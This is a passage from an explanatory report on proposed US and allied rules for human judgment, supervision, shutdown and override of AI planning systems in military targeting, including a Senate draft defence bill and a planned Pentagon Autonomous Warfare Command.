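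Congress has considered rules that would apply to planners more directly. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the text did not explain what this judgement would look like. The draft would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These records would make overrides easier to review if they also included the commander's reasons.

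Allied forces use different wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares three phrases used by Australia's coalition partners and reports that 42 states support "meaningful human control". Neither "appropriate judgment" nor "meaningful control" specifies whether a commander may change a weight, replace a plan or only stop it.

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command two months after the defence secretary proposed it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command uses AI planners, its procedures may have to specify which decisions a commander can override.
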